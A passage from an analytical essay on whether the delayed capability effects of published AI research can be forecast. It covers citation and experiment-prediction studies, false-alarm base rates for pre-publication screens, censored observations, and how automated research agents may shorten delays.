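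All these forecasts use years of citations that don't exist on the day of publication. *MIRAI* (2026) points out the same limitation in other well-known methods, including one by Weis and Jacobson that predicts a paper's importance in the citation network.

Attempts to find sleeping beauties early can need even more hindsight. *Identifying Potential Sleeping Beauties Based on Dynamic Time Warping Algorithm* (Hu, Chen and Cui, 2023) compares the citation curves of 5,245 highly cited AI papers from 1990 to 2010 with that of Einstein's 1905 paper on Brownian motion, a famous sleeping beauty. Its algorithm stretches or squeezes time so that curves of different lengths can match. The paper reports 52 sleeping beauties among the closest 1% and 262 among the closest 5%, but these counts are simply 1% and 5% of 5,245, so any benchmark would have produced them. Every paper in the sample was also already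 famous and had 10 to 30 years of citations. The method sorts old papers, and its accuracy at predicting new ones has not been measured.

### Forecasts from the paper alone

*LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a paper's citations can be forecast at publication, using 2 million papers from 2005 to 2020. The system was given each paper's title, abstract, authors, venue and references, with all citation counts cut off at the publication year. On papers from 2018 to 2020, which were newer than any it had trained on, its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.9 for citations one year after publication and 2.4 for citations after five years. If it forecast 10 citations after five years, a typical miss would be an actual count of about 4 or 25.

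The factor of 2.4 would be useful for many purposes, but five years is too short to see most of the delays that matter here, so a forecast of three citations for a sleeping beauty would count as a success. When the team altered one detail at a time in 20 computer science papers, the venue affected the predictions most. That makes sense for citations, but appearing at a famous conference doesn't make a method work better.

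Hindsight can also enter through the language model inside the system. The inputs stop at publication, but the model learned from text written years later. Cao and colleagues argue that it can't have memorised citation counts, since language models without further training did very badly on the task. This rules out simple recall, but a model trained after 2020 may still have learned which topics became important. *SciImpact* (2026) gives models only titles and abstracts and finds similar accuracy for papers from every period between 2001 and 2020. However, removing dates from an abstract doesn't remove what a model has learned about its subject from later text.

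*FAME* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which forecasters predict the impact of papers from the two months after a cut-off date. Even in this design, the language models receive 30 example papers with impact scores that the researchers collected later. A test completely free of later information would have to withhold those scores too.

Human reviewers rate papers without hindsight. *ReviewGuard* (2026) examines 2,365 rejected papers that were later published. The reviewers' ratings barely differed between papers that got few citations and papers that got hundreds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewers, because nearly all rejected papers had poor ratings, which left little room for differences. Still, it shows that a low rating from experts is weak evidence that a paper won't matter. An AI system separated the same papers far better, but it rated them after their citations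 had accumulated.

### Forecasts of AI experiments

A capability effect depends on whether a method works, so tests of how well experimental results can be predicted are more relevant here than citation forecasts. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training. The task was to predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks. At least one idea in every test pair came out after June 2024, and the system could read only papers from before then.

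Off-the-shelf models did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. After training on 6,000 older pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a literature search was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On 45 harder pairs about language models, the system was right on 64.4%. Groups of five experts, voting on each pair, got 48.9%, about the same as chance. The system was also right on 21 of 33 unpublished ideas. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is only suggestive.

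In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict the size of a gain as well as its direction from a description of the change. They compared its predictions with the results of 2,653 experiments in nine settings, which took about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. Across five settings, the model's ranking of untried changes had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true ranking. When it could also read the results of earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77. Records from other settings helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in five pre-training settings.

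A correct result can mislead in a new setting. In one case, a variant of the Muon optimizer had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method predicted that it would help in Nanochat too. It did harm there because Nanochat already used Muon. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly without seeing any records, presumably because it could read the existing recipe.

Even an experiment's immediate result depends partly on chance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments on unpublished AI research problems, given the earlier experiments in the same project. It also repeated 24 experiments nine times each to measure how much the scores varied by chance. A naive forecast assumes that the next score will equal the last one. The best models closed about half the gap between that forecast's error and the error that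 chance alone would cause.

These three tests used almost entirely forward-looking information, so they are much better evidence of foresight than the citation studies. But none of them tested late effects. The pre-training experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues used models with 100 to 190 million parameters, a range too narrow to reveal many crossovers. A method still below its crossover point loses the comparison, so a perfect forecaster in the test by Wen and colleagues would reject some of the methods that later matter most. The 77% measures skill at predicting a paper's results table, which the paper's author already has.

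To measure how well delayed effects can be predicted, researchers would have to record forecasts at publication, including the expected cause of delay and a range of dates, and then wait. Testing an old language model on events after its training would be faster, but the model would have to be old enough for late effects to have appeared since. A model trained in 2024 can so far be tested on only two years of events.

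### Why most warnings would be false alarms

Suppose, generously, that somebody builds a screen that works. Assume that 1% of published results eventually have large late capability effects, that the screen catches 70% of them, and that it raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. For 10,000 results:

| | Large late effect | No large late effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 990 | 1,060 |
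| Not flagged | 30 | 8,910 | 8,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 1,060 flagged results, or 6.6%, are true cases. The screen still helps, since a flag raises the chance that a result is a true case from 1% to 6.6%, and no flag lowers it to 0.3%. But withholding every flagged result would hold back about 14 harmless results for each true case.

Catching more of the true cases hardly helps. If a screen found all 100, still only 9% of the results it flagged would be true cases. Cutting the original screen's false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise its share of correct flags to 41%. The rarity of true cases matters just as much. If only one result in 1,000 has a large late effect, 0.7% of the original screen's flags are correct.

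Nobody knows how often published results have late effects on capabilities. Estimates for delayed recognition range from less than one paper in 10,000 to one in 100, depending mainly on the cut-off, but they measure citations, not capability effects. A safety researcher's results also aren't a random sample of all published results. Work on how language models reason surely affects capabilities late more often than work on, say, bird identification.

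A flagged result has a 6.6% chance of being a true case, so withholding it makes sense only if the harm from a true case is more than about 15 times the benefit lost by withholding a paper (assuming that withholding works at all). It is usually better to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. If a second screen had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first screen's, it would leave 49 true cases and 99 false ones, raising the chance of a true case to 33%. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because two reviewers who read the same small-scale results will tend to miss the same things.

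### Results with no effect yet

Evaluators will be tempted to check such a screen too early, which would make it look less accurate than it is. Suppose late effects appear at a constant proportional rate, with half appearing within six years. After three years, 29% will have appeared, so about 20 of the 70 correctly flagged results will have had their effect. An evaluator who counts the other 50 as mistakes will conclude that only 1.9% of the flagged results were flagged correctly, when the true figure is 6.6%.

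Those 50 results are unresolved. Statisticians who study survival have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they call the observations censored. The remedy is to use each case only for the years in which somebody watched it. Suppose that 4 of 100 results from 2020 had effects within two years and 12 more did in the following four. Of 100 results from 2024, 4 have had effects so far. Dividing 20 effects by 200 results gives 10%, which is too low for the six-year rate because half the results are only two years old. The better calculation treats the periods separately:

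- In the first two years, 8 of 200 results had effects, so 96% were still waiting.
- In the next four years, 12 of the 96 results that were still waiting and old enough to observe had effects, so 87.5% of those were still waiting.
- The share with an effect within six years is 1 − 0.96 × 0.875, or 16%.

This assumes that the 2024 results will behave like the 2020 ones. It also doesn't cover what happens after six years, and making a final judgment about backpropagation after six years would have been a serious mistake.

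Dropping recent results would be safer than calling them failures, but it discards information about how quickly effects are arriving now. Keeping only results that have already had effects is worse, because it includes recent results only if their delays were short. Delays would then seem to be shrinking even if nothing had changed.

Secrecy also leaves some cases unresolved, because a method with no known effect may already be in a closed model. An accurate record would list such a method as having "no public effect by December 2026". This is less satisfying than a yes or no, but it doesn't have to be retracted if a technical report later shows that the method was used.

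### What automated research agents change

Delays measured in the past partly reflect how long people took to read, connect and test findings. AI agents now do some of this work. In the main experiment of Jaffe and Sherburn, 20 models worked on eight research problems, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning. Each model planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on one chip for up to 40 hours. Human experts worked under the same rules. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts using 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

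Agents seem most likely to shorten delays by recombining published methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the final submissions by novelty. None contained an invented component, but most of the more efficient attempts combined published components in a way that did not appear in the literature. About 72% of the human submissions did the same. An agent can therefore make an old method useful without original ideas, by trying it with the right other method.

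However, the strongest submissions did not borrow non-obvious ideas from other fields. Agents have shown that they can combine closely related ideas, but the longest recombination delays probably involve more distant ones. Wider reading might help. When Jaffe and Sherburn stopped an agent from sitting idle while its experiments ran, it searched the literature much more widely and became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. How an agent reads also matters. In experiments by Wen and colleagues on a sample of 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 was 39% accurate with abstracts alone and 53% accurate with summaries of whole papers. An agent that reads whole papers would be more likely to find an old method's useful details when they are in an appendix.

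Cheap agents also ease Weitzman's bottleneck, but only while the computing for each test is cheap. If using an agent instead of an expert cuts the cost of a test 32-fold, from $9,123 to $282, the hypothetical field that needed 99 years to test all its pairs of ideas could finish in about three. About $100 of each cost is for computing, which the agent doesn't reduce. If every test needed 1,000 times as much computing, it would cost about $109,000 with an expert and $100,000 with an agent. The agent would save only 8%, and the search would still take about 91 years.

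Agents could run fewer tests by predicting results first. In each of eight rounds of simulated research, Wang, Liu and colleagues had a language model choose 3 experiments from a growing list of candidates. Giving it records from other settings increased the best gain it found by 11.6%. But a predictor that learns from small models will learn to skip methods that fail in them, so careless use could lengthen the delay for methods that depend on scale.

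Agents should also be good at replication, since they can rerun a ten-year-old method on each new base model. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much identical runs differed, and ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An agent that works this way will report that some old methods now work when the improvement is only noise. Agents also do worse without a clear score to aim for, and people looking for a use for an old result often don't have one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure.

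Other delays have causes that agents can't get around by reading or reasoning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists human labour, data and compute as possible bottlenecks, with compute needed for experiments, training and running the agents. It estimates that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, made AI research at least 15% more productive. The rough figure so far is 9%, and it has been rising. Agents might help design a chip, but a factory still has to make it. Agents also don't decide when a company releases a model, and a new architecture still has to wait for the next pre-training run.

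Authors can now rely less on obscurity to delay a result's effects on capabilities. A result that needs one chip and a closely related result to combine with might once have gone unused for years until the right person read it, but an agent might now find the combination in an afternoon. The efficiency advantage in *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so estimates based on older delays are likely to be too long for results of this kind. They may still be reasonable for results that need a thousandfold increase in compute.

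### Comparing the causes

Delays are most predictable when the author can measure the obstacle and somebody publishes its rate of change. Scheduled hardware comes closest to meeting both conditions, followed by cost and scale. Delays that depend on recombination are the least predictable.

| Cause of delay | Evidence available at publication | What an author can forecast | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
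| Gain grows with training compute | Results at several model sizes; trend in training budgets | Whether large models would benefit; a wide range of dates | Treating a loss in small models as final, or trusting an exact crossover |
| Method needs a more capable base model | Success rates on component steps; results on the best available model | A rough date if accuracy improves smoothly | Reading a zero score as proof that the method can't work |
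| Missing hardware or data with a schedule | Product roadmaps and funded projects | The earliest date, often to within a few years | Overlooking a second missing complement |
| Missing invention | A description of the unsolved problem | What to watch for, but no reliable date | Assuming that steady effort means steady progress |
| Recombination with unrelated work | How general the finding is; how easily others can test it | A somewhat higher or lower chance of an effect | Taking the lack of a known use as evidence of safety |
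| Cost | Current cost per task; a range of price trends | When a fixed level of performance becomes affordable, to within a factor of several | Using token prices when the number of tokens will also fall |
| Release decisions and secrecy | Public statements; private plans, for insiders | Very little from outside | Mistaking a late release for a late capability |

An author could go through these questions before publishing:

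1. Could a company with a frontier model use this now, and would it gain more than the small experiments suggest?
2. Does the gain or loss change with model size when every size is properly tuned?
3. If the method fails, does it fail completely, or does the model sometimes get part of the way?
4. What is the one thing that would make this result much more useful, and is anybody already building it for another reason?
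5. Does the result explain an ability that developers want, or give them a quick test for it?
6. Could an agent with one chip and access to the literature find a useful combination within a month?
7. What probability and range of dates would the author put in writing today, and what evidence would settle the forecast?
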